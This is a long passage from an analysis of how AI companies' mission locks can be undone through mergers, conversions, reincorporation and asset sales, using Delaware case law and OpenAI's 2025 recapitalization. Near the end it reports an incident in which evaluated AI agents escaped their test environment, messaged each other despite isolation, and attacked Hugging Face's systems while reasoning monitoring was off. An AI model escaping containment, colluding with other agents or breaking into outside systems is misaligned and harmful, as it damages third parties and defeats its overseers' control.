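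Under Section 251 of the Delaware Code, *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations*, each company's board approves a merger agreement, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must normally adopt it. The section does not give any class of shares a separate vote. The agreement can rewrite the surviving company's entire charter. It can also cancel any class of shares or convert it into other shares or cash.

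### Two vetoes and one missing phrase

In April 1998 Avatex, formerly National Intergroup, whose 80% clause had defeated Centaur, created a subsidiary called Xetava. Avatex announced that it would merge into Xetava, which would then rename itself Avatex. The merger would convert Avatex's preferred stock into common stock and eliminate the charter that protected that preferred stock. The preferred holders were to get about 73% of the new common stock, although the plaintiffs alleged that their shares represented all of the company's value.

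Avatex had given its three series of preferred stock different rights:

| Series | Its vote under the charter | Vote on the Xetava merger? |
|---|---|---|
| Series A | Two thirds must approve a change to the charter | No |
| First Series | Two thirds must approve a harmful change "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" | Yes |
| Second Series (none outstanding) | A majority must approve almost any merger | It would have had one |

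The Court of Chancery ruled against the First Series too. It relied on *Warner Commun. v. CHRIS-CRAFT INDUSTRIES*, in which Chancellor Allen held in 1989 that Warner's preferred holders had no class vote on its merger with Time. Allen reasoned that the exchange of their shares, not the accompanying change to the charter, harmed them.

Chief Justice Veasey (1998), in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp*, reversed the decision because Warner's charter had lacked the words about mergers that Avatex's contained. Avatex argued that those words covered only a merger in which it survived with an amended charter. Veasey pointed to the word "consolidation", which means a transaction in which a new company replaces all the combining companies. That leaves no old charter to amend, so the drafters must have meant to cover charters that disappear as well.

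Four years later, the venture capital firm Benchmark lost a similar case. It had invested $25 million in Juniper Financial, a credit card company. A Canadian bank, CIBC, later invested $145 million and gained a majority of the votes and the right to choose six of the eleven directors. When Juniper ran short of money again in 2002, only CIBC was willing to provide more, and it offered $50 million for new stock that ranked ahead of Benchmark's.

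Juniper first considered a charter amendment but chose a merger instead because it saw that Benchmark's class might be able to block an amendment. A new subsidiary would merge into Juniper, and the merger agreement would restate Juniper's charter. The older investors' combined claim in a liquidation would fall from about $115 million to $15 million, and their stake from about 29% to 7%.

Juniper's charter gave Benchmark's class a vote on any new senior stock and on changes that would "materially adversely change" its rights. Vice Chancellor Noble (2002), in *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Richard Vague*, found that neither provision clearly applied to a merger. Juniper had adopted the charter after *Avatex*, so its drafters should have known which words would cover one. The charter also gave the class a vote if Juniper merged into another company, unless that company was a wholly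 owned subsidiary. A guardian shouldn't agree to that exception, even though mergers into subsidiaries are often housekeeping.

Noble was deciding only whether to halt the merger before a trial, so he ruled on how likely Benchmark was to win. But the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision in 2003, and Business Law Today notes that investors who lose their rights this way are said to have been "Benchmarked". A guardian at an AI company that needs money would be in a similar position. Juniper told the court that without CIBC's $50 million it would probably face liquidation, in which Benchmark would get nothing. A judge who hears that from a company is unlikely to interpret an unclear veto broadly.

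Noble also recounts two rulings that affect mission locks more directly. In a 1992 case, the court held that the words "or otherwise" after "by amendment" weren't enough to cover a merger. In a 1999 case about the delivery company UPS, the court said that a supermajority clause written for amendments would not have applied even if the merger had deleted the right the clause protected. A merger can therefore avoid a high voting threshold as easily as it can avoid a class vote.

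### How Tern could lose its special share

With a merger, Tern's investors could avoid both the 75% threshold for changing its purpose and the panel's veto over losing its right to elect directors. They would need four steps:

1. Tern's board creates a subsidiary, Tern Merger, and owns all its stock through Tern.
2. The board approves an agreement to merge Tern Merger into Tern. Ordinary shares stay as they are, and the panel's share becomes a right to one dollar. The restated charter names "wide access to AI" as the purpose and lets ordinary stockholders elect all five directors.
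3. Holders of just over 5 million votes adopt the agreement.
4. Tern files the merger with the state.

The investors and employees have 5.5 million votes between them, so they can complete the third step over the founders' objections. The panel's share has no vote on the merger.

As with an amendment, the investors must first win over one of the panel's three directors. Section 251 also requires at least 20 days' notice of the meeting to every stockholder, including those who can't vote, which would give the panel time to replace that director. The new board majority could then call off the merger if the merger agreement lets the board terminate it before it takes effect. But if the investors and employees can act by written consent, they may not have to hold a meeting or give 20 days' notice.

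The panel could also ask a court to stop the merger as inequitable. Veasey decided only whether the First Series had a vote and did not rule on claims about the directors' conduct. Tern's directors would struggle to justify a merger with an empty company whose main effect was to remove their own overseers. A judge might well stop it, but a veto would spare the panel that uncertainty.

Appraisal, the right to have a court set a fair cash price for shares after certain mergers, would be useless here because a share with no economic rights is worth close to nothing, even if it carries a lot of power.

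### A clause that closes the route

Tern's founders could have prevented this with a consent right attached to the panel's share:

> While the special share is outstanding, the company may not, without the written consent of the share's holder, (a) change or remove its purpose or any public benefit provision; (b) change, convert, redeem or cancel the special share, for cash or anything else; or (c) take part in a transaction after which the company, its successor or any new parent does not have both the same purpose and an equivalent special share. This applies whether the company acts by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion, domestication, transfer, continuance or otherwise, and whether or not it survives.

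The opening words are there because of *Avatex* and *Benchmark*. Copying the *Avatex* clause would leave two gaps, because it was written to protect investors. One is that it covered only changes that harmed the preferred stock's own rights, and changing the company's mission does not harm rights such as dividends. Paragraph (a) therefore names the purpose explicitly.

The second gap concerns mergers for cash. The Avatex investors conceded that they would have no class vote on a merger that cashed them out, but the court did not rule on this. The concession makes sense for investors who want a return on their money, but a guardian's veto must prevent a cash-out, so paragraph (b) mentions cash.

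Paragraph (c) deals with a sale. A buyer can create a subsidiary and merge it into Tern, so that Tern survives with the buyer as its only ordinary stockholder. The panel might keep its share and still elect three of Tern's five directors, while decisions about money and products move to the parent company's board.

Such a buyer may not have to show anyone Tern's new charter before the vote. If a merger exchanges all of a company's shares for cash or for securities other than the surviving company's stock, section 268 of the Delaware Code lets the board approve an agreement that omits the surviving company's charter. The buyer's board can settle the text later. A guardian whose only right is to advance notice could therefore read the whole agreement without learning what would happen to the mission.

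A merger that places a new holding company above the old one without a stockholder vote is much safer. The board can do this unless the charter requires a vote, but the holding company's charter must repeat the old company's provisions, apart from details such as its name, and each old share must become a holding company share with the same rights. Tern's panel would therefore hold the same special share in the holding company.

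Anthropic's charter needs the same check. Once the board proposes a merger, the founders' votes alone meet the default threshold for approving it. Unless the charter gives the trust consent rights that clearly cover mergers, the trust must rely on its directors to stop one.

### Conversion to another state or another form

Unlike a merger, a conversion needs no second company. Section 266 of the Delaware Code lets a Delaware corporation become a corporation of another state, a partnership or a limited liability company (LLC). It remains the same entity and keeps its property, contracts and debts, but it gets new governing documents. Its shares can be exchanged for something else or cancelled. Changing form can matter more than changing state, because a Delaware LLC's agreement can eliminate its managers' fiduciary duties.

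Until August 2022, a conversion needed the approval of every outstanding share, voting or non-voting. Tern's panel could have blocked one with its single share, and so could any employee with a few shares. The legislature then reduced the requirement to a majority (DiVincenzo and Darby, 2022, *Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law in 2022*). The old rule was weaker protection than it sounds, since a company could already leave Delaware by merging into a shell company in another state. But a merger took more paperwork than a conversion, so the change made it easier for a majority to leave.

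Section 390, which covers moves to other countries, was amended a year later. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2023 Proposed Amendments to the General Corporation Law* describes the same reduction in the required vote, from unanimity to a majority. A company that moves abroad under this section may also remain a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law then continues to apply to it.

Under Delaware law, if a company incorporated before 1 August 2022, any charter term that restricts mergers also restricts conversions, unless the charter expressly provides otherwise. The Delaware Code's *Domestication of non-United States entities* applies the same rule to moves abroad, with a cutoff of 1 August 2023. A company founded in January 2023 with a veto over "any merger" therefore has a veto over a move to Ireland but not necessarily over one to Nevada. Anthropic dates from 2021, so both rules apply to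 it if its charter restricts mergers. Newer companies must name conversions in their merger clauses, as DiVincenzo and Darby suggest.

These rules don't extend a clause that mentions only amendments. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, had a charter article requiring two thirds of the voting power to amend or repeal certain provisions. When its board proposed reincorporating in Nevada in 2024, a stockholder argued that the move needed the same two-thirds vote because the new charter would replace those provisions. The Delaware Court of Chancery read the article as a rule about charter amendments, much like the one in *Warner*, so the move needed only a majority, which the company's founder controlled.

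### Tripadvisor leaves for Nevada and Tesla for Texas

If the documents permit a move, the leading case gives guardians little reason to hope that a court will examine the motives behind it. In 2023, the travel company Tripadvisor and its parent, Liberty TripAdvisor, decided to convert from Delaware to Nevada corporations. Gregory Maffei held 43% of the parent's votes, and the parent held 56% of Tripadvisor's votes but only about 21% of its economic value. Management told both boards that Nevada would give directors and officers more protection from lawsuits.

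Both conversions passed, although most other stockholders did not support them. Assuming that Maffei and the parent voted all their shares in favour, 5.4% of Tripadvisor's minority stockholders and 30.4% of the parent's voted for conversion.

Two stockholders sued, and Vice Chancellor Laster refused to dismiss the case. He reasoned that protection from future lawsuits was a benefit that the directors and Maffei would not share with other stockholders. The conversions would therefore have to pass "entire fairness" review, in which a court examines both the process and what stockholders received.

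The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Gregory B. Maffei v. Dennis Palkon* (2025) and applied the business judgment rule, under which courts rarely second-guess directors. The timing of the move was decisive because the plaintiffs had not alleged that it would defeat any existing or threatened claim, or that it was preparation for a particular deal. The court drew on earlier cases about decisions made on a "clear day", before any dispute has arisen.

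The people in control can reincorporate the company in another state before any dispute arises, then change the mission later under that state's law. A guardian that suspects such a plan should put any existing legal complaint in writing before the board votes, because a court may look harder at a move that would extinguish a known claim. Even then, PBC directors may gain little by escaping liability for neglecting the mission, because they face so little of it.

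Tesla's move was less one-sided. The Court of Chancery struck down Elon Musk's pay package in January 2024, and Tesla's board then proposed converting the company to a Texas corporation. In June, about 84% of the votes cast by holders other than Musk and his brother were in favour. But many shares weren't voted, and those in favour came to about 63% of all outstanding shares. If Tesla's charter had clearly required two thirds of outstanding shares to approve a conversion, the company would have stayed in Delaware.

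### Delaware, Nevada and Texas compared

When a company reincorporates in another state, a supermajority clause or special share survives only if the new charter repeats it. The new state's law governs anything the new charter doesn't address.

| | Delaware | Nevada | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default vote to drop benefit status | Majority of votes | Two thirds of every class | Two thirds of votes |
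| Default vote on a merger or conversion | Majority of votes | Majority of votes | Two thirds of votes, which the charter can lower to a majority |
| Directors' liability for damages | The charter can excuse carelessness but not disloyalty | Only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing breach of law | At listed companies, similar to Nevada |
| Ownership test for stockholder suits | 2%, or $2 million of stock if listed, for suits over a PBC's balancing duty | 2% of a class for suits over the benefit, though a director can also sue | Listed companies may require up to 3% for suits on the company's behalf |

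Texas has the best default voting thresholds of the three for a company without a guardian, provided that the company's charter doesn't lower them. Its rule on shareholder lawsuits is much less helpful. Tesla adopted the 3% ownership requirement in 2025. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion of stock, so hardly anyone except a founder or a very large fund could sue on the company's behalf.

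Moving from Delaware to Nevada may help or harm a company's mission, depending on who controls the board. According to the Delaware Supreme Court, Liberty TripAdvisor's management told its board that Nevada directors have no duty to seek the best price in a sale and may consider people other than stockholders. A cautious AI company might want that freedom even without benefit status. But the same rules protect directors who abandon the mission, so the move strengthens whoever controls the board. Nevada may be a reasonable choice if an independent guardian has that control.

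### What a purpose clause would have been worth at xAI

xAI had already dropped its Nevada benefit status when Musk combined it with X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. The companies' owners exchanged their shares for shares in a new holding company, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. In February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX, a Texas corporation, acquired the combined business in another exchange of shares that valued it at $250 billion.

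Even if xAI had kept its benefit status, its purpose was so broad that a board could have said a social network or a rocket company served it too. Nevada's class vote might have mattered more, because xAI's outside investors could have refused to approve a merger that ended the benefit status. They would probably have used that power to bargain over the price. Several had also invested in X, so they, like Musk, were on both sides of the first deal.

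Musk could also have avoided the vote by keeping xAI as a benefit corporation owned by the holding company. The purpose clause would have remained, but the holding company would have been the only stockholder able to enforce it, and could have voted to remove it at any time. The directors could also have sued to enforce the clause, but the holding company would have chosen them. Nevada law would have made it difficult to sue over the X deal, even though Musk was on both sides. Tripadvisor's management described the state's statutory business judgment rule as the only standard there for judging directors, including in deals with a controlling stockholder.

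The purpose clause alone would therefore have given very little protection in either merger. An independent guardian with the clause proposed for Tern could have refused both deals unless the new parent adopted the same purpose and issued an equivalent special share. In the first deal, this would have given a safety panel power over a social network's parent company, which Musk might have accepted. In the second, SpaceX's stockholders would very probably not have let a panel of AI guardians choose most of a rocket company's directors. The guardian would more likely have blocked that merger or consented in return for a narrower lock on the AI business.

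## Following nonprofit control into a minority stake at OpenAI

The charity that guards OpenAI's mission controlled the whole business until October 2025. It now owns about a quarter of the company and still appoints every director. The restructuring changed both what the charity can earn and what it can decide, and these changes are best judged separately.

### From a charity to a special class of shares

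Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with no shares for investors to buy. Fried and Reiter explain that its directors are also its only members and choose their own successors. The founders promised to advance AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

Donations did not cover OpenAI's costs. In 2019 the directors moved the business and staff into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. Investors and employees could earn only a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and all profit above those caps belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to make money for investors. They used that control to dismiss Altman in November 2023, then reinstated him within days when the staff revolted.

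In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end nonprofit control. Its for-profit subsidiary would become a PBC, and the nonprofit would keep some shares and run charitable programmes in health care, education and science. Press reports in January 2025 valued the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had started a review that October, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, was also examining the plan. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025), Jennings hired a Manhattan law firm and the investment bank Moelis to help her staff. Her spokesperson said that the state rarely intervenes in this way, and that when it does, the cases mostly involve nonprofit hospitals. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would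 stay in control.

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. It turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC and removed the profit caps. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and a warrant entitling it to more shares if their value rises far enough. Microsoft held 27%, and other investors, along with current and former employees, held the remaining 47%.

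### What the charity gave up in money

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) uses a 2023 press report to estimate that the nonprofit previously owned about 2%, in addition to its claim on everything above the caps. OpenAI has not published the details of the caps, so any comparison needs an assumption about them.

Suppose the caps would have been full once OpenAI was worth $1 trillion to its owners. Call that amount C and the company's eventual value V. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received 2% of V up to C. Above C, it would have received

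0.02C + (V − C).

Under the new terms it gets 0.26V, plus whatever the warrant adds.

| Eventual value of OpenAI | Old claim | New 26% stake, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in 2025. At that value, the new stake is worth 13 times as much as the old claim. The old claim is worth more than the new stake once V passes about 1.32 times C, or $1.32 trillion here.

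The warrant narrows the gap only if OpenAI's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. The company would then be worth about $5 trillion, assuming it issued no new shares. To match the old claim at that point, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 80%. OpenAI has called the extra shares significant but has not said how many there would be.

Whether the charity gained or lost depends on how likely the extreme outcomes are. If OpenAI will end up worth either $500 billion or $5 trillion, and one ignores the warrant, the charity's old claim is worth more than its new stake once the chance of the larger outcome exceeds about 4%. If the caps had been reached only at $3 trillion, the threshold would be about 14%. OpenAI's stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Anyone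 who thinks it has a fair chance of succeeding should conclude that the charity gave up more than it received.

The new stake has a practical advantage because the Foundation can spend from it now, while the old claim might never have paid anything above the 2%. The Foundation announced in March 2026 that it would spend at least $1 billion within a year, and Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion that September. But the warrant also gives the Foundation a reason to want rapid growth, which Not For Private Gain warns could bias its decisions on whether a model is safe to release.

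### How a quarter of the shares controls every seat

The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, but its power over the board comes from a special class of shares called Class N. (Anthropic uses the same name for its shares without general votes.) As long as the Foundation keeps one Class N share, it has a majority of the votes in director elections, so it would still choose every director even if OpenAI sold enough new shares to reduce the Foundation's stake to 5%.

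Other stockholders do have a say in removing directors. The Foundation can remove any director. Holders of two thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can too, but they may not remove more than a third of the board in any 12-month period.

Microsoft's stake makes removal harder. If each share carries one vote, the October 2025 figures leave 74% of the votes outside the Foundation, and a two-thirds majority of those is a little over 49% of all votes. All the other investors and employees together had 47%, so they could not remove anyone without Microsoft. Microsoft would need nearly half of their votes to remove anyone.

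That calculation follows Fried and Reiter's reading of the charter. Not For Private Gain assumes that the Foundation's own shares count towards the total, which would make removal even harder because opponents would need 90% of everyone else's votes. But dilution would then gradually weaken the Foundation's control. If its stake fell to 10%, opponents would need only 74% of the other votes. Fried and Reiter's description is more specific and probably right, but Article V of the charter is worth checking because the answer determines whether selling shares affects control.

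Fried and Reiter think this removal power matters little, because the Foundation can immediately replace anyone the stockholders dismiss. Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use it against directors they consider too committed to the mission. Both are partly right. Investors cannot put their own people on the board, but they can remove a director who delayed a profitable model, which could discourage later directors from doing the same.

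The nonprofit also lost some control that no class of shares restored. Its directors used to manage the business directly, but now they mostly choose the people who do. The recapitalization also ended OpenAI's promise that the nonprofit would govern AGI once it existed, and the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The nonprofit may still be able to block an unsafe AGI system, but it has no general right to decide whether or how OpenAI sells a safe one.

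### What needs the Foundation's approval

The memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI quotes or summarizes six actions that the company cannot take without the Foundation's written approval:

1. Change its corporate governance guidelines.
2. Amend the article of its charter that states the mission.
3. Agree to a "deemed liquidation event", which usually means a merger or sale that changes who owns a company, or sell material assets.
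4. Issue more Class N shares.
5. Create or issue other shares that vote on directors, with exceptions for Class B shares, including those it issues in acquisitions.
6. Change its charter or bylaws, "by way of merger or otherwise", in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

These vetoes are much better than those Tern's panel had, because they cover the mission itself as well as the guardian's own rights. An amendment that weakened Class N would need the Foundation's approval in addition to the usual board resolution and stockholder vote.

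After *Avatex* and *Benchmark*, it matters that the words about mergers appear in the sixth item but not in the second, which protects the mission. Suppose OpenAI Group merged with an empty subsidiary and emerged with a different public benefit in its charter. If every stockholder kept the same stake, the merger might not count as a deemed liquidation event. The Foundation would then have to show that the new purpose harmed its Class N shares more than other shares. That argument is reasonable, since the Foundation holds those shares to protect the mission, but a court might not accept it. Adding the words about mergers to the second item would remove the doubt.

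For now the gap is mostly theoretical, because the Foundation chooses the directors who would have to propose such a merger. A wider weakness is that the Foundation can agree to give up its Class N shares. California's memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board and sets no minimum vote. Unless the Foundation's own documents require more, Delaware's default rules apply, so on a board of ten, six directors can hold a meeting and four of those six can carry a decision.

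The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that is separate from its corporate charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and to help it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. Jennings's office considered the inclusion of these principles a key concession. But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would have to be in the corporate charter to bind the company legally. A drafter who wants such a promise to hold even if the company later changes its mind should put it in the corporate charter, which the special shares protect.

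### What the attorneys general hear, and when

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware's terms require the same notice for all of these except a headquarters move.

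The attorneys general have three weeks to object to a change, but they cannot veto it. If they think it would betray the charity's purpose, they have to persuade the Foundation or go to court. Three weeks is very little time for that, given that Jennings spent more than a year reviewing the original restructuring.

California has some protection against a rushed notice. The notice must contain all the material facts, and an incomplete one doesn't count as filed. The attorney general can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense. In a complicated deal, a dispute over whether the notice is complete could easily last longer than the 21 days.

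The list has omissions:

- It does not mention a change to the *Foundation's* own mission. The memorandum confirms only that this mission stays the same "as of the Recapitalization".
- It does not mention giving up the Class N shares voluntarily, which would need no charter amendment. This would probably count as a change of control, but OpenAI could argue that it isn't one if no new owner takes control.
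- It covers the headquarters but not the legal home. OpenAI Group could stay in San Francisco and become a Nevada or Texas corporation. If the new charter repeated every Class N right, the Foundation might not have to notify California.

Jennings may hear of such changes anyway. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a commitment to give her advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. This commitment is broader than California's list but less specific.

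### The same people on both boards

At the closing, the Foundation had eight directors, seven of whom made up the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, is a machine learning professor who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sit on the board of the company it is supposed to oversee.

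When the company needs the Foundation's approval, the same nine people make the proposal as company directors and then decide as Foundation directors whether to allow it. Between the two steps, their duty is supposed to change from the usual PBC balancing to the mission alone. The attorneys general require them to attend annual training on the difference, which the company's chief compliance officer helps teach.

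The 2025 terms required that, by late October 2026, at least one director besides Kolter serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's. OpenAI had not named anyone by September. Even with a second such director, most of the Foundation's directors would also sit on the company's board, and so would be judging their own proposals. A drafter could fix this by requiring approval from a majority of the Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board.

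Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. Vélez and Vince also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides whether a director's outside interests matter.

Fried and Reiter consider the overlap from the investors' perspective. In their view, it puts people whom investors can't easily replace in direct charge of the business, as in 2023. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current directors and that they were unlikely to do anything drastic soon. But he said a governance structure has to last for decades, and their successors may be less agreeable. That is mildly encouraging for someone who worries about the mission, because any bolder directors who join later will still have the board's powers.

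### What the safety committee can stop

The charter requires directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", and they face no liability for doing so. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has its own power to require precautions, and can stop a model's release even if the model passes OpenAI's usual risk thresholds. A contract must also give the committee an effective right of approval over company actions related to safety and security.

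Outsiders cannot tell how far this reaches, because OpenAI has not published that contract or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Fried and Reiter think the scope could be wide, since many AI projects probably raise safety questions. Not For Private Gain criticizes the mission-only rule for not clearly covering lobbying, where profit and mission can also conflict.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays to two models, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that the company had not pushed back. This is the best available evidence that the Foundation's control is more than a formality, though he did not say how long the delays were or what they cost.

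A harder test came that summer, when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models it was evaluating had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. In an earlier warning sign, agents had crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. It has acknowledged that its system for monitoring the models' reasoning did not run on those tests.

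A veto over releases could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee would have needed to know about the tests and have authority over how the company ran them. It may well have had that authority, since its mandate covers model development. It is unknown whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents.

It is also unclear who would do the committee's work. Its members are part-time directors, and all of them except Kolter also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. That description leaves out the nonprofit's power to stop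 the company's products, and it suggests that the directors may not think of oversight as the nonprofit's main job.

### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

A charity has no stockholders to sue its directors, so the state takes their place. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere. The San Francisco Foundation published a petition that relied on this authority to support action against OpenAI.

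Changing a charity's purpose is harder than changing a company's. Delaware lets a nonprofit amend its certificate of incorporation, but under charity law, the assets the nonprofit already has generally stay tied to the purpose for which it collected them. The directors therefore can't free the Foundation's shares from that purpose just by rewriting its mission. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its goals and no power to act in ways that clearly threaten them.

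Besides attorneys general, a charity's own trustees can sometimes sue. The San Francisco Foundation's petition cites *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), in which the California Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees sue over their claim that the other trustees were abandoning osteopathy for another kind of medicine. A dissenting director of the OpenAI Foundation might be able to do the same, which is another reason to want directors who are independent of the company. Members of the public usually cannot sue, even though they are the beneficiaries.

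Musk, a co-founder who had left the nonprofit's board in 2018, tried to enforce its purpose in court. In early 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had breached a founding agreement with him. He dropped the suit that June, filed a similar one in August, and later tried to stop the restructuring. The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and former board members testified that Altman had misled them. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May.

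The verdict leaves the attorneys general free to act, because they were not parties to the case. California's memorandum also preserves the state's rights in any other dispute, and Bonta's agreement not to object was conditional on OpenAI having given him complete information. If OpenAI breaks the memorandum, California can sue in San Francisco Superior Court. The main practical limit is probably political, since an attorney general must decide that a fight with one of the state's most valuable companies is worth the trouble.

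### The critics' case and OpenAI's answer

In April 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* opposed the first plan. It argued that although OpenAI was trying to build AGI, its charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. If so, needing more money to build AGI could not by itself justify giving up nonprofit control. The letter also argued that nonprofit control was so important to the purpose that removing it would breach the directors' duty to the charity's beneficiaries.

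OpenAI argued for restructuring on the grounds that AGI would take far more money than its founders had imagined. By the time it answered its critics in a letter to California's attorney general on 15 May, it had conceded that the nonprofit would control the new company. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit's board decided this after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general, and that the nonprofit would also become a significant shareholder.

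The nonprofit's continued control did not satisfy critics, because the value of control depends on the duties of the people who exercise it. Three days before OpenAI's letter, Not For Private Gain had responded to the May announcement by pointing out that directors of the old subsidiary had to put the mission first, whereas directors of a PBC need only balance it against other interests unless the charter requires more. The final charter requires more only on safety and security. The group later called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, but still contrary to the charity's mission.

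In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer group Public Citizen urged both states to reject a version of the plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. It argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, whatever control the nonprofit had on paper. If that is true, the 2025 terms protect a form of control that had already stopped working.

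Fried and Reiter criticize the same structure for the opposite reason. Their worry about unaccountable guardians applies more strongly to OpenAI than to Anthropic, because OpenAI's investors have no override and PBC duties barely restrain the Foundation's directors.

The evidence so far better supports the first set of critics. Since the recapitalization, the Foundation's visible failings have been slow appointments and thin staffing. The delays its committee requested caused no public conflict. The danger Fried and Reiter describe could still appear under different directors, but for now the Foundation seems much more likely to do too little.

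### The routes still open before a listing

OpenAI's lock has no stockholder override, so the easiest ways to undo it depend on consent. The Foundation's board could surrender its Class N shares, perhaps in exchange for more stock to give away. Its directors would have to explain why this served the mission, and they might argue that the Foundation could do more good with more money than with control of OpenAI. The reasoning behind the December 2024 plan was similar.

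OpenAI could also ask the states to change the 2025 terms. Fried told Gioino that this wouldn't surprise him if the structure made it difficult to list the company at a reasonable valuation. The parties to California's memorandum can end it by mutual written consent, without a judge's approval or a public hearing. Both attorneys general are elected, so a successor may grant a request that one of them refuses. A new agreement would not by itself change the company's charter, but the Foundation could then approve the amendments with much less fear of a lawsuit.

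The least visible route is for the Foundation to keep all its powers but not use them, which requires no new documents. Its directors could reappoint the same people to the company's board, read "safety and security" narrowly and leave the committee without staff. An attorney general could challenge this as a breach of duty, but neglect is harder to prove than a sale. The memorandum requires meetings twice a year with Foundation directors and quarterly with company executives, and these are the best chance of noticing the neglect.

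A stock market listing would test several of these points. OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidential listing papers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It said that it had not chosen a date and that "it may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). By September, press reports suggested it would list in 2027 or sooner. At that point, the Foundation still held its Class N shares, and the company had not amended its charter since the recapitalization.

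Selling shares to the public would dilute the Foundation's 26% stake but would not reduce its power to appoint directors unless OpenAI also changed Class N. If the listing created new kinds of shares that vote on directors, the Foundation would have to approve them in writing. Not For Private Gain has asked the Foundation to publish any such approval. A listing would also lower the amount of stock needed to sue over the directors' balancing duty, from $10 billion at a $500 billion valuation to $2 million.

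The public version of OpenAI's listing papers should answer some of the open questions, as Anthropic's did about its trust. A reader can first compare the new charter's Class N provisions with those of October 2025, then look in the exhibits for the contract that gives the safety committee its right of approval. If the company can terminate that contract without the Foundation's consent, the committee's veto is much weaker than it appears from the attorneys general's terms.

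## Checking whether staff, technology and contracts can leave the locked company

OpenAI's vetoes bind only one legal entity, OpenAI Group PBC. Much of what makes an AI company valuable can leave that entity without any change to its charter. Researchers can resign, and suppliers of computing power can sign with another customer. A company can also copy its model weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. If enough staff, contracts and technology move to a company without a lock, the original lock stays in force but protects very little.

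### Which departures need a vote

Suppose Tern's investors give up on changing its purpose and look for a buyer for its technology instead. Under Section 271 of the Delaware Code, a sale, lease or exchange of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets needs approval from the board and, after at least 20 days' notice, from holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock. No class of stock gets a separate vote. If the board agreed, Tern's investors and employees could approve the sale with their 5.5 million votes. Tern would still have its purpose clause and its panel after the sale, but its only asset would be cash.

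Smaller sales usually need only the board's approval, and the assets sold can be a large part of the company. In *Gimbel v. Signal* (1974), the Delaware Court of Chancery let a conglomerate sell its oil business without a stockholder vote, although oil was its original business and made up 41% of its net worth. In *Hollinger* (2004), the same court required no vote on the sale of the Telegraph newspapers because a profitable business remained, although the newspapers were worth more than half of the parent company. An AI company that sold its most advanced model and kept a profitable business in older ones might not need a vote either.

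| Transaction | Who must agree by default |
|---|---|
| Sale of substantially all assets | The board and holders of a majority of outstanding votes |
| Sale of one division or one model | Usually the board alone |
| Exclusive licence to nearly all the technology | The board, and possibly stockholders if the licence amounts to a sale or lease |
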